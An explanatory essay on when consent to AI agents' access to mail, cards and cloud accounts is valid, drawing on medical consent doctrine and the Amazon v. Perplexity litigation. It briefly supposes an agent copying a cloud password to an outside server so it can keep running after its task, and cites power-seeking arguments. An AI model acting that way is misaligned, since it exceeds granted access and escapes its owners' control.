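# Valid consent when people give AI systems access and resources

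## What does consent change, and what makes it valid?

Consent is permission to do something that the person receiving it would otherwise have a duty not to do. A patient consents to an operation, a homeowner to a visitor, and a shopper to a charge on a card. Consent is valid when it makes the act permissible, and not all consent does. If a surgeon lies about the risks of an operation and the patient then signs the consent form, the signature does not make the operation permissible.

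The same question now comes up with AI agents, which are programs built on AI models that take actions such as sending mail, running commands or spending money. An agent needs access to somebody's data, accounts, money or computers, and people often grant that access by answering a request on a screen. The provider (the company that builds or runs the agent) then treats the answer as permission. Whether it is permission depends on what the person knew, what pressure they were under and whether they were able to decide. Medical ethicists and courts have spent decades working out rules for these matters.

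### What a "yes" changes

Renzo's *Defective Normative Powers* (2022) starts with a traveller who is late for a flight and asks to borrow a friend's car. When the friend agrees, the traveller no longer has a duty not to take the car, though the act of taking it is the same. Consent also lets a neighbour enter a flat to water the plants and a pizza seller take a customer's money. It is the difference between an assistant who opens an employer's private mail and a snoop. Hurd, in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, a review of a book on consent in criminal law, writes that consent daily "turns trespasses into dinner parties".

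Even faultless permission has limits. In Renzo's terms, it makes an act permissible *pro tanto*, meaning as far as the owner's own right is concerned. If a friend lets you take their car for an unimportant trip when their family badly needs it, taking it may still be wrong. Permission also covers an act only under a particular description. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, a man who lets a physician touch his testicles as part of a cancer examination has not agreed to the same touch for some other purpose.

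Philosophers disagree about what a person must do to consent. On the "mental state view", deciding to waive one's right is enough, even if nobody hears of it. On the "behavioural view", one must also communicate the decision, or at least try to, by speaking, nodding or opening a door. Renzo tests these views with a parent who sees on a security camera that an estranged son is about to take money from the parent's car. The parent has no way to reach him and silently decides to let him have it. Renzo thinks the parent has consented, so the son is not stealing, though trying to take the money without asking was still disrespectful. Renzo admits that many readers will disagree.

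In Renzo's account, both views hold that the outward act is not enough by itself, and for requests on a screen this matters more than their differences. Someone who clicks "Allow" by accident while reaching for another window has communicated a decision they never made. But whoever receives consent needs a way to tell that they have it, or they risk wronging people without knowing. Renzo counts this as part of the purpose of consent, which serves the person who receives permission as well as the person who gives it. Clicks and signatures are useful because they show the recipient that consent was given, but a click that does not reflect a decision serves neither person.

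### The conditions

Medical ethics has the most developed account of when a "yes" counts. Beauchamp and Faden, two American bioethicists, give the usual list in their encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* (1995). In the terms used from here on, the conditions are:

- competence, also called capacity: the person is able to understand the choice and to make it;
- disclosure: the party asking for permission tells the person the facts that matter to the decision;
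- understanding: the person grasps those facts;
- voluntariness: nobody controls the decision through threats or other pressure;
- authorisation: the person actually gives permission, and knows that this is what they are doing.

Beauchamp and Faden also describe a longer list of seven elements, which adds the professional's recommendation and splits the final step into deciding on a plan and authorising it.

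Authorisation is worth listing as a part of consent, even if it can look obvious, because many doctors have left it out. In a 1982 survey by Louis Harris and Associates, American physicians were asked what "informed consent" meant to them, and only 26 percent gave an answer that had anything to do with the patient agreeing or giving permission. In reply to a related question, 9 percent mentioned the patient making a choice or stating a preference. Most seemed to think informed consent meant the doctor explaining things to the patient. Beauchamp and Faden object that a patient who hears an explanation and stays silent has authorised nothing. Going along with a proposal or giving in to it isn't authorisation either.

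They also warn against setting the bar too high. If consent required full disclosure and complete understanding, nobody could give it. The usual solution is to require disclosure and understanding only of material facts, roughly those a reasonable person would need to choose. Courts have used several tests of what is material, and these tests matter a good deal for AI agents. Disclosure is also less basic than the list suggests. A patient who specializes in the relevant field does not need the standard explanation, which indicates that disclosure is mostly meant to produce understanding.

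How strictly the conditions apply depends on the stakes. A nurse taking blood owes the patient much less explanation than a surgeon does. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry lists factors that make the requirements stricter: the risk and impact of the procedure, controversy over the values involved, the privacy of the body part, and the practitioner's conflicts of interest and lack of supervision. Some requirements apply even to a blood test, since it is wrong to force one on a patient who refuses.

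One reason to let patients decide, even though they are not medical experts, is that they usually know their own interests better than doctors do and care about them more. But protecting patients' interests does not explain why doctors must respect a competent Jehovah's Witness who refuses a transfusion and may die as a result. Most bioethicists since the 1970s have appealed instead to autonomy, the person's authority over their own life. Autonomy does not fully explain the rules either, because doctors may not strap down a patient who refuses a safe operation over a simple factual mistake, although his refusal is uninformed and so hardly autonomous. Other writers justify consent as a way to prevent force and fraud, or to keep the public's trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry also raises a newer problem for the protection argument, which is that language models may one day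 reliably predict which treatments a patient will be glad to have had. If protection were all that mattered, doctors could rely on a good enough prediction instead of asking. Most people's sense that the doctor must still ask suggests that protection is not the only reason for requiring consent.

### Where the conditions came from

For most of its history, medicine did not apply the modern conditions for valid consent. One ancient Greek text in the Hippocratic tradition advised physicians to "conceal most things from the patient". This changed first in research. In 1947, American judges at Nuremberg who had tried Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners set out ten principles for research on human beings. *The Nuremberg Code* begins by stating that the subject's voluntary consent is "absolutely essential", and its first article already contains most of the modern conditions. The subject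 must have legal capacity, must be free from force, fraud, deceit and duress, and must know and comprehend enough to make "an understanding and enlightened decision".

In ordinary medical care, the requirement for informed consent came through the courts. The phrase "informed consent" entered American case law in 1957 with the California Court of Appeal's *Salgo v. Leland Stanford etc. Bd. Trustees*. Martin Salgo's legs were paralysed after doctors injected a contrast drug into his aorta for an X-ray. He, his wife and his son testified that nobody had told him about the procedure. The doctors disputed this but admitted that they had not explained the details or the possible dangers. The court held that a physician is liable for withholding facts that a patient needs for "an intelligent consent", and may not play down known dangers to get the patient to agree.

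The same passage gave doctors some discretion over how to discuss risk, because a list of every remote danger might frighten a patient away from a fairly safe operation. The court left unclear how a doctor could use that discretion and still make the "full disclosure" it also required. Salgo's side lost its award when the court reversed the judgment, because the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that the events themselves gave rise to an inference of negligence. Historians trace the phrase "informed consent" to Paul Gebhard, a lawyer who took part on the side of the hospital and the doctors, according to the list of counsel in Open Casebook's *The Patient-Provider Relationship*. Katz and Holder's encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* describes the early doctrine as judges' "groping efforts" to define what doctors must tell patients.

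Fifteen years later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, was much firmer in *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972). The case concerned a nineteen-year-old FBI clerk with back pain. His surgeon, William Spence, recommended a spinal operation, and when the clerk's mother asked whether it was serious, Spence answered "not anymore than any other operation". The day after the surgery the clerk fell from his hospital bed, and within hours he was paralysed from the waist down. Spence testified that about one percent of such operations could be expected to end in paralysis even without a fall. He had not mentioned the risk because he thought telling patients might deter them from surgery they needed.

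The judges replied that true consent "is the informed exercise of a choice", and that the choice belongs to the patient. They noted that treatment without the patient's authorisation may count as battery, the same wrong as an unwanted blow. They also ruled that the medical profession's own customs do not determine how much doctors must reveal. They sent the case back for a new trial rather than finding Spence liable, because the cause of the paralysis was in dispute.

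In 1979 the US government published *The Belmont Report*, in which a national commission set out principles for research on human subjects. It divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness, and treats an agreement as valid "only if voluntarily given". Investigators must check that subjects have understood the information, and check more carefully when the risks are more serious. The commission found prisoners a hard case because respect seems to require letting them volunteer like anyone else, but prison may subtly push them into research they would otherwise refuse.

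### Real authorisation and approval on paper

By the 1980s hospitals had forms and procedures for obtaining consent, and "informed consent" had come to mean two things. Faden and Beauchamp's best-known contribution is to separate them. In one sense, informed consent is an autonomous authorisation, which means that a person intentionally authorises someone to do something, with substantial understanding and substantial freedom from control by others. In the other sense, it is any approval that is effective under an institution's rules.

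A person can authorise something autonomously without giving consent that is valid under an institution's rules, and the reverse can also happen. A mature fifteen-year-old may understand an operation fully and authorise it freely, but her approval is still ineffective under most hospitals' rules because of her age. An adult may sign every page of a form without understanding any of it, and the hospital's paperwork will still be complete. Beauchamp and Faden think autonomous authorisation should be the benchmark for judging the rules, but not the only consideration, because a hospital also has other patients to treat and cannot spend unlimited time educating each one.

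Software makes formal approval very easy to obtain. When a user clicks "Allow", the provider can record the click and its exact time. That record is better evidence of approval than many hospitals have, but it is poor evidence that the user understood what they were allowing.

### Fraud, duress and incapacity in law

Lawyers usually presume that an agreement holds and ask whether some defect undoes it. Under the California Civil Code's *Chapter 3. Consent* (2010), "apparent consent is not real or free" if someone obtains it through duress, menace, fraud, undue influence or mistake. The list was the same in January 2026. A defect counts only if the person would not have consented without it, so under this rule a lie that made no difference to the decision does not undo the contract.

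Most of these defects correspond to a failure of one of the conditions for valid medical consent. Fraud undermines disclosure and understanding, while duress, menace and undue influence make consent less voluntary. Incapacity, which the law treats as a separate defect, is a lack of competence. But the match is inexact. A contract can bind someone who badly misunderstood it through nobody's fault, whereas a doctor who notices that a patient has misunderstood a serious risk is expected to explain it again.

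The law also distinguishes agreements that are void from those that are voidable. A void agreement never had any effect. RVCC's *Real Assent*, a chapter in an open law textbook, gives physical compulsion as the standard case, such as when someone grabs a person's hand and forces it to sign. A voidable agreement is in force until the wronged party cancels it, and that party may choose to keep it. Lehman and Phelps's *Voidable* lists fraud, misrepresentation (a false statement of fact), duress and lack of capacity among the usual grounds for cancelling. In a dispute over an insurance settlement, the Supreme Court of California quoted the state's rule that a party who wants to cancel must give notice promptly after discovering the facts.

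Cancelling an agreement works well when the other side can pay back money, but badly when they have obtained information. If someone gets access to a mailbox by fraud and copies the letters, the owner can cancel the agreement, but the other person will still know what the letters say. For this kind of access, it matters more whether the permission was valid when it was given, and tort law (the law of civil wrongs such as trespass and battery) has a rule based on that question. Under a 2019 draft of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Torts*, a person is not liable for otherwise wrongful intentional conduct if the other party gave "legally effective consent" to it. One click can therefore both accept a contract with a provider and permit an entry that would otherwise be a trespass, and a defect need not affect the contract and the permission in the same way.

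### Why the question arises for AI

Money, information, computing power and access to other people's accounts are useful for almost any purpose, whether curing a disease or winning an election. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) uses this to make an argument that was already familiar to AI safety researchers. He defines power as roughly whatever helps many different agents pursue many different objectives. A system that makes plans, and that understands the world well enough to see how power would help it, will then tend to have a reason to gain and keep power whatever its final objective, even if nobody built in a desire for power. If the objective is bad, people may face a system that works to keep the power it has.

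The argument that AI systems have an incentive to acquire resources doesn't specify how they would get them. A system could break into an account or ask the owner for the password. Asking seems far less worrying because the owner can refuse. A request also usually has an innocent explanation. An AI agent that answers mail needs access to a mailbox, so its request looks the same whether it serves the user's task or some other objective.

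An AI system that asks for access is more reassuring than one that takes it, but only if the permission it gets is valid. If the system hides what the access is for, or asks someone with no authority over the account, the owner has had no more say than if it had taken the access without asking. Even valid permission doesn't guarantee safety, since people might validly grant, one permission at a time, more control than they could get back.

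The following invented case tests the conditions. An accountant at an eleven-person firm uses an AI agent that the firm rents from a provider. Near the end of the quarter, she tells it to chase the unpaid invoices and get the books ready to close. Three requests appear on her screen, one after another.

The AI agent asks the accountant for access to the office mailbox, which all the staff use and clients write to, so that it can find invoices and send reminders. It also asks for a company card to pay for small online services it may need, and for the firm's cloud account to store and process documents. The cloud account holds the client files and can also be used to rent computing power by the hour. The firm's owner set up all three, and the accountant has the login details. Each request comes with a one-line reason and two buttons, and she clicks "Allow" each time.

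## Whose permission does an AI agent need, and who receives it?

When the accountant clicks "Allow", it is not obvious who gives permission and who receives it, as it would be if someone asked a neighbour to come in and water the plants. The mailbox belongs to the firm, many of the emails in it come from clients, and the program asking for access is rented from another company.

### The user's tool, the provider or the AI system

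In law, software is not a person. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the rules on acting for others, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them" because a program has no legal capacity to hold rights or take on obligations (quoted in Wu 2026, *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*). So an AI agent is not a legal agent, meaning a person or company that acts for somebody else (the principal) with the principal's authority.

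Consent frees its recipient from a duty. An instrument has no duties, so permission for an AI agent must free some person or company, and calling the agent an instrument doesn't settle which one. The recipient may be the user, if the agent is simply her tool. Connecting it to a mailbox is then like installing a new mail program. Nobody new gains access, so she needs no more permission than she already had. But if the recipient is the provider, an outside company is entering the mailbox and needs consent from whoever has the right to give it.

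If the AI system were the only recipient of the permission, the owner of the mailbox would have nobody to hold to the terms, because no court can order an AI system to pay damages for going ahead after a refusal. A well-designed AI agent does still use the owner's answer much as a person would, to find out whether it may go ahead.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

American courts have started to decide whether an AI agent needs the user's permission or the provider's. The leading case concerns Comet, a web browser that the AI company Perplexity launched in July 2025. Its optional AI agent, the Assistant, can shop on Amazon through a user's own account. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) describes how the Assistant works. When the user asks for a product, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser window and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which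 send back instructions for navigating the site. The web pages themselves travel only between Amazon and the browser on the user's computer.

Amazon told Perplexity before Comet came out that it did not want the Assistant in its store, according to *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) by the law firm Ropes & Gray. Comet sent Amazon the same identifying text as Google's Chrome browser, which made the Assistant hard to tell apart from a human shopper. According to Amazon's complaint, as summarised in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August 2025, and within 24 hours Perplexity had released a version that got round it. In a cease-and-desist letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) also raised its customers' interests, writing that Perplexity's terms gave the company broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping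 histories while disclaiming responsibility for keeping them secure. Amazon sued four days later.

Amazon's main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal hacking law from 1986. The act forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it, and a victim can sue over losses of at least $5,000 in a year. Amazon reached that figure by counting the hours its staff had spent on tools to block Comet. The dispute was over whether the shoppers' permission, which nobody denied they had given, was enough.

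On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, a federal trial judge in California, found that a user's permission was probably not enough for Perplexity's Comet browser to enter that user's Amazon account. She wrote that Comet entered the accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in PPC Land's *Court blocks Perplexity's Comet browser from Amazon's accounts* (2026). She granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while the case continues. It barred Perplexity's AI agents from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site and required Perplexity to destroy the customer data it had obtained there.

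Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, which the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, decided in 2016. Power ran a rival social media service, and Facebook's users let it into their accounts. Power continued after Facebook told it to stop. The court held that Power needed permission from both the users, who controlled their data and pages, and Facebook, which stored the data on its servers. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarizes the rule as allowing a platform to shut out a third party even when users have willingly shared their passwords.

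The injunction never took effect because the Ninth Circuit paused it the following week, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). Three judges heard the appeal in June. One of them, Eric Tung, said that much of the case depended on finding the right analogy, and suggested that the user might be "giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, according to a news report that Stockopedia carried.

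The judges' ruling of 4 August rejected that view. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) sets out the reasoning. The court found that Perplexity itself did not communicate with Amazon's servers, because only the user's browser did. It also found that Perplexity was not getting in by means of the Assistant. The user "accesses" Amazon's computers, and the Assistant helps. The Assistant could not be the intruder either, because the CFAA punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, and the Assistant is a tool "however advanced" it may be.

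The panel also noted that courts read unclear criminal laws in favour of the accused, and that on Amazon's reading, shoppers themselves might have committed a crime by helping Perplexity gain access. It pointed out that the court in *Power Ventures* had assumed that Power accessed Facebook and had focused on whether the access was authorised. Amazon's claim under a similar California statute failed for the same reason as the federal one.

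The panel was asking who enters Amazon's computers, which is only part of the question of consent. Perplexity still receives pictures of the inside of a customer's account, and the customer's permission for that can only go to Perplexity. A single click can therefore let a user use her own tool on a shopping site and also let an outside company see inside her account.

### What the panel left undecided

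The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI", in a passage quoted by McCarthy (2026) in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. They did not rule on tort claims, and a footnote leaves Amazon free to regulate its users through its terms of service. Because they found that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, they did not need to decide whether it would have needed Amazon's authorisation. The two-permission rule of *Power Ventures* therefore still applies to any company that does access another company's computers. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) adds that the result might differ for a provider that controls its AI agent more closely or whose own servers contact the website. The ruling also left open the dispute over Comet passing for Chrome, according to the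 litigation-services company HaystackID. Because the appeal concerned a preliminary injunction, the judges assessed only who is likely to win.

On 18 August, Amazon asked the Ninth Circuit to rehear the case before a larger group of its judges (Yona, 2026). A software industry association supported the petition, arguing in its brief that the ruling "creates profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its AI agent (MLex, *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI*, 2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court rejected Amazon's latest challenge on 10 September and left the ruling in place.

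Amazon then returned to the trial court with an amended complaint. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 21 September that Amazon accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what Perplexity's own servers showed. The accusation could matter a good deal because the August ruling rests on a description of how Comet works. The panel took that description largely from a brief by EFF, a digital rights group that sided with Perplexity, though Rijo notes that the panel found it consistent with both parties' accounts.

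### Whose errand is it?

Wu, a lawyer who agrees with the result, thinks the court picked a test that won't last. Many AI agents no longer run on the user's computer. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, already used its own virtual computer. Under a test based on which machine contacts the shop, making a purchase from a data centre instead of a laptop could turn the provider into an intruder, even though the user made the same request and the shop received the same order.

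Wu would have courts presume that an AI agent carrying out a user's task is an extension of the user and shares her right to enter. The presumption fails if the platform shows that a particular access served the provider's own purposes. The idea comes from agency law, where authority to act for someone covers only what they asked for and what is "necessary or incidental" to it. In *Joel v. Morison* (1834), an English court limited a master's liability to what a servant does on the master's business, excluding any frolic of the servant's own.

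Wu thinks Perplexity passes this test. The trial court found that the Assistant sent account data to Perplexity to carry out the user's task, and there was no evidence in the record that Perplexity used the access for its own projects. Wu even excuses the disguise, arguing that it only let the shopping continue after Amazon blocked the tool.

The test explains what a user agrees to better than the panel's does. Someone who asks for a pair of shoes accepts that the provider must see the shoe page, but she has not agreed to let it build a business on her order history. The test is harder to apply when one screenshot serves both the errand and the provider's business. Wu argues that a provider goes beyond the errand when it uses the session for more than the user's immediate command requires. By that standard, the errand covers reading the page but not keeping a copy to train the next model.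 Amazon objected to this kind of reuse in its letter, but it complained about what Perplexity's terms allowed, which is weaker evidence than proof that Perplexity had done it.

Wu's rule has a further problem when an AI agent has aims of its own. Suppose the accountant's AI agent, while chasing invoices, copies the password of the firm's cloud account to an outside server so that it can keep running after the task is over. She did not ask for this, and the provider did not want it. Carlsmith argues that a planning system has some use for more resources under almost any objective, which is a reason to take this possibility seriously. Wu's rule covers only the user's purposes and the provider's. If the platform cannot connect an access to one of the provider's objectives, Wu treats it as authorised to the same extent as the user's own entry would be, so access the AI agent gained for its own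 ends would be treated as the accountant's.

That conflicts with the principle Wu starts from. Copying the password is neither necessary nor incidental to collecting invoices, so the accountant's permission doesn't cover it, whoever's purpose it served. The simplest repair is to ask only whether the access belonged to the user's task, and to stop looking for a rival errand. (If the AI agent also hid its purpose when it asked for access, there is a problem of deception as well.)

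The repair settles whether the access had permission but not who should be liable for it. The victim of a servant's frolic can sue the servant, but a program has no money and no legal duties, so the victim of its frolic goes uncompensated unless the user or the provider is liable. Hacking law does not help much, because it requires intent. "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" asked John Hinderaker, another of the judges at the June hearing. Wu attributes the intent to the user whose errand the AI agent was running, which seems unfair to an accountant who intended only to get some bills paid. A claim that the provider was careless in building or supervising the system fits the facts better, and the panel left such claims open.

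### Granting access to an employer's property

Permission must come from someone with the right to give it, whoever receives it. A person can meet the other conditions for valid consent, such as understanding what they are agreeing to and agreeing freely, and still lack that right. For example, a tenant can invite a friend into her own flat but not into the one next door.

Employees often grant access to things they do not own, and agency law has two tests for whether this binds the employer. An employee has actual authority to do what she reasonably believes her employer wants, based on what the employer has said and done. This authority need not be written down. For example, a bookkeeper who has ordered the firm's stationery for years has actual authority to order more. Apparent authority depends on what an outsider reasonably believes. If the owner introduces an employee as the head of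 purchasing, a supplier may rely on that, even if the owner has privately told the employee to buy nothing without asking.

The outsider's belief that an employee has authority must be based on something the employer did, so she cannot create apparent authority just by announcing that she has it. Having a password is also weak evidence that she may let another company into an account. It shows that she can open the account, and perhaps that the employer trusts her to use it for her work.

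Apparent authority protects people who deal with a firm in good faith, since they can't inspect its internal instructions, but it is weaker than the owner's consent. When a provider reasonably relies on an employee who had no actual authority, the law may hold the firm to the deal, and the provider may be blameless, but the owner still hasn't agreed to the access. A provider that sells to businesses can avoid this problem by asking, when a firm signs up, which employees may connect which accounts. If it never asks, its belief that the person clicking had authority looks less reasonable.

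### Other people's messages

A shared mailbox also involves people outside the firm. A client who writes to an accounting office expects the staff to read her letter, and the office would not normally be expected to ask her before a trainee opens it. By sending the letter, she has accepted the ordinary handling of office mail. Whether that handling includes processing by an AI provider again depends on whether the provider is an extension of the firm or an outsider.

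Courts applying California's wiretapping law have faced much the same question. In *Graham v. Noom* (2021), which Wu discusses, a federal court treated a company that recorded a website's communications as "an extension" of the website because the company did not use the data for its own purposes. Other judges, including the one in *Ambriz v. Google* (2025), apply a stricter test and ask whether the company is able to use the data for itself, even if it has not done so. The statute deals mainly with messages in transit and may not reach mail already in an inbox, but the two tests would divide providers in the same way. A provider that reads the invoices and does nothing else with them, but keeps the ability to reuse them, would be part of the office under *Graham* and an outsider under *Ambriz*.

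The stricter test seems better for confidential material. A client has no contract with the provider and can't see what it does with her letter afterwards. The firm can't consent for her, because it owes her a duty of confidence and only she can release the firm from it.

Information about bystanders can also appear in less obvious places. An Amazon account may show the address of a friend who once received a present, and an agent that takes a screenshot of that page sends the address to the provider. Requiring the friend's consent for every such glimpse would be absurd, just as nobody asks permission to leave an address book open in front of a spouse. Consent is required only where an act would otherwise infringe somebody's right, and showing a page that mentions someone usually doesn't. This changes if the provider starts to collect the addresses. Some harms are spread so thinly across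 society that no individual's permission could settle them, so they need remedies other than consent.

### Platforms that object

On the evening of 20 September 2026, the day before news of the amended complaint, Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. Constantin reports that Amazon used a popup to tell customers who sent Muse to shop there that an unauthorised AI agent broke the conditions they had agreed to. Amazon had asked Meta to leave its store out of Muse, and Meta had declined. An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to food delivery apps, which the spokesperson said should work openly and respect a business's choice not to take part. Amazon also says that Muse appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at launch that Muse cannot see passwords or payment methods.

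The popup relies on a promise made by the customer. IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon addresses its rules on AI agents to the users who deploy them, so if anyone is breaking the rules, it is the customers rather than Perplexity. The Ninth Circuit's reasoning shields the provider by treating the user as the one who accesses the platform, which leaves her exposed under the platform's terms. Amazon may close the accounts of people who break those terms, though Wu found no sign in the record that it had done so to anyone using the Assistant.

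Amazon and Wu disagree about whether a platform's objection should count when the account belongs to the user. MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that Amazon's petition called website owners "best positioned" to guard against rogue AI agents. Wu replies that someone with a right of access does not lose it by choosing the wrong tool. He draws on *Van Buren v. United States*, where the Supreme Court refused to treat access as unauthorised just because its purpose was forbidden. He also notes that Amazon runs its own AI agent, "Buy for Me", which shops on other retailers' sites. Eric Goldman, commenting below McCarthy's article, sees problems either way. Ordinary people could become liable by accident if every site's wishes had legal force, but site owners need some power to keep out hostile visitors. He adds that Amazon had made its wishes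 perfectly clear.

*Power Ventures* suggests a rough division of authority, since it gave users control of their data and Facebook control of its machines. By that division, a shop has a good claim to decide which buyers it deals with and how they identify themselves, but a much weaker claim to stop a customer from having software read her own order history. If the platform objects, the user's consent is still valid, but it was only one of the permissions the AI agent needed.

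### The accountant's three requests

The mailbox is the easiest of the three. Sending reminders is the accountant's job, and the firm already rents the AI agent, so its owner has presumably accepted that the provider will handle some office mail. The accountant probably has actual authority to connect the agent to the invoices. She is much less likely to have it for the whole mailbox, which also holds her colleagues' correspondence and what clients have told the firm in confidence. The owner can decide about the office's own mail without asking all eleven people. The firm needs its clients' agreement to give the agent access to confidential letters, perhaps in the contract they signed when they hired the firm, unless the provider is bound to use the mail only for the firm's task.

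Whether an employee can let an AI agent use the company card depends on what the owner has told her she may spend. If she regularly buys small online services for the office, she can probably have an agent buy similar ones, and because the agent is only an instrument, those purchases are the firm's. If she has the card number only to reconcile the statements, she can't authorise any purchases, though a seller who doesn't know this may still have a claim against the firm. The bank that issued the card may also have rules about who can use it, and some sellers, like Amazon, may refuse to deal with AI agents.

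Her permission is weakest for the cloud account. She has the login because the files are there, but her bookkeeping job doesn't suggest that she may let a program rent computers by the hour at the firm's expense. The owner has to decide that. The client files raise the same question of confidentiality as the mail, on a larger scale, and the cloud company has its own terms. If the AI agent runs on the AI provider's servers and logs in from there, the provider may also count as the one entering, a situation the Ninth Circuit set aside. The accountant can't tell any of this from a one-line reason and two buttons, but she can ask the owner.

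## What must a person be told before granting access?

Suppose the owner tells the accountant that she may decide about the mailbox herself. She now has the authority, but her only information is one line on a screen. Courts have used three standards for what doctors must disclose: what the profession customarily tells patients, what a reasonable patient would want to know, and what matters to the particular patient. Each standard leads to a different conclusion about the mailbox request.

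### Three standards

Under the professional standard, a doctor must tell patients what other doctors ordinarily tell theirs. The D.C. Circuit rejected this standard in *Canterbury* in 1972, when most American courts that had faced the question used it. The judges doubted that doctors had a shared custom about disclosing risks, and feared that courts would mistake the lack of a custom for a custom of not disclosing them. They also objected that the standard lets doctors decide how much patients are entitled to know.

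A provider could easily meet this standard. If most AI agents ask for access to a mailbox with one line of text and two buttons, then that is enough. But the industry hasn't even agreed on when to ask. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) compared six widely used coding tools in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. By default, three ask before using their built-in editor to change a file in the user's project, and the other three make the change without asking.

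*Canterbury* requires doctors to disclose material risks, rather than only those that doctors customarily disclose. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant in deciding. Doctors don't have to list every remote danger, and they can leave out risks that everybody knows about, such as infection after surgery, or that the patient has already discovered. Materiality depends on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be, so doctors may need to mention even a very small chance of death. They must also describe the alternatives and what will probably happen without treatment.

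The accountant's prompt fails this standard. A reasonable person in her position would want to know whether the AI agent can open the whole mailbox or only the invoices, whether copies of the mail leave the office, and whether reminders go out before anyone has checked them. There is still little evidence on what users find material. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that they care whether an action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened. Accountants may have other worries, but they very likely share these.

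The UK Supreme Court added the third standard to the second in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Mrs Montgomery, who was short and had diabetes, faced a 9 to 10 percent risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during birth. Her obstetrician did not mention it because the risk of serious injury to the baby was much smaller, and because she believed that women told about it would ask for a caesarean, which she thought was not in their interests. The baby's shoulders did get stuck, and the child needed lifelong care. The court held that the risk was material, and that a risk also counts as material if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would probably consider it significant.

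The judges took that addition from an Australian case, *Rogers v Whitaker* (1992). A woman already blind in one eye had asked anxiously about the risks of an operation, and nobody told her that it might blind her other eye. The D.C. Circuit had considered making doctors disclose whatever the individual patient would find significant, but decided that this would force them to guess. The Australian rule requires less guessing because it covers only what the doctor knows or should know the patient would find significant.

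An AI agent may know far more about its user than a surgeon knows about a patient. Suppose the accountant wrote to it last week that one client, Hartley, is suing the firm and must hear only from the owner. An automatic reminder to a client would be a minor nuisance at most offices, but sending one to Hartley would be a serious mistake. The information is already in the AI agent's records, so the provider can't excuse failing to warn her by saying it would have had to guess. The rule covers only information the provider already properly holds, and doesn't justify reading more of her mail to find out what she cares about.

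Professional opinion still has some influence under the newer law. In *Between the Reasonable and the Particular*, Dunn, Fulford and colleagues (2018) describe a tension in that law, because English doctors use the professional standard to decide which alternative treatments are reasonable to offer, and only then fit the discussion of risks to the patient. The same problem could matter a good deal with software, since a provider that never builds a way to connect only one folder has no such alternative to disclose.

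American rules vary from place to place. *Clinical Informed Consent and ABA*, a guide for behaviour analysts, follows the most stringent legal requirements so that it is safe to use anywhere. A provider that shows the same prompt in every state has the same reason to follow the most stringent requirements.

### Why the asker owes an explanation

These cases are about doctors. The D.C. Circuit stressed that patients depend on their physicians for information, and that this kind of trust creates duties beyond those of an ordinary business deal. But some philosophers have defended disclosure on grounds that apply to anyone who asks for consent. Those grounds would apply even if a provider argues that it merely sells software and that customers should look after themselves.

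Bromwich and Millum (2013), in *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, imagine two trials of a drug with four risks, A to D. One researcher knows only about A and B. She discloses both and adds that there may be unknown risks, and her volunteer's consent seems valid. The other researcher also knows about C but says exactly the same thing. Her volunteer understands it equally well, yet his consent seems invalid. The only difference is that she withheld a risk she knew about. By choosing which facts he could consider, she took control of his decision.

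Bromwich and Millum call this "fraudulent disclosure", but it doesn't require bad intentions. In 1963, researchers in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients without telling them what the cells were, because they worried that the word "cancer" might frighten the patients. Bromwich and Millum reply that this worry suggests the patients would have cared what the cells were. The same goes for the worries of the surgeon in *Canterbury* and Mrs Montgomery's obstetrician. If a provider drops a sentence from a prompt because fewer people click "Allow" when they see it, that is good evidence that the sentence was material.

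Bromwich and Millum's argument covers only what the asker knows. A researcher who carelessly misses a widely reported risk fails in her professional duty, but she gains no control over the volunteer, so his consent may still be valid. Deliberately avoiding the knowledge, however, does count as control. This distinction is hard to apply to a large company, where one team may have the test results, another may design the prompt, and the AI system writes the one-line reason. Perhaps nobody who worked on the prompt knew the error rate, but the company did and could have told them. Keeping the figure from the prompt's designers looks much more like deliberately avoiding the knowledge than like an honest oversight.

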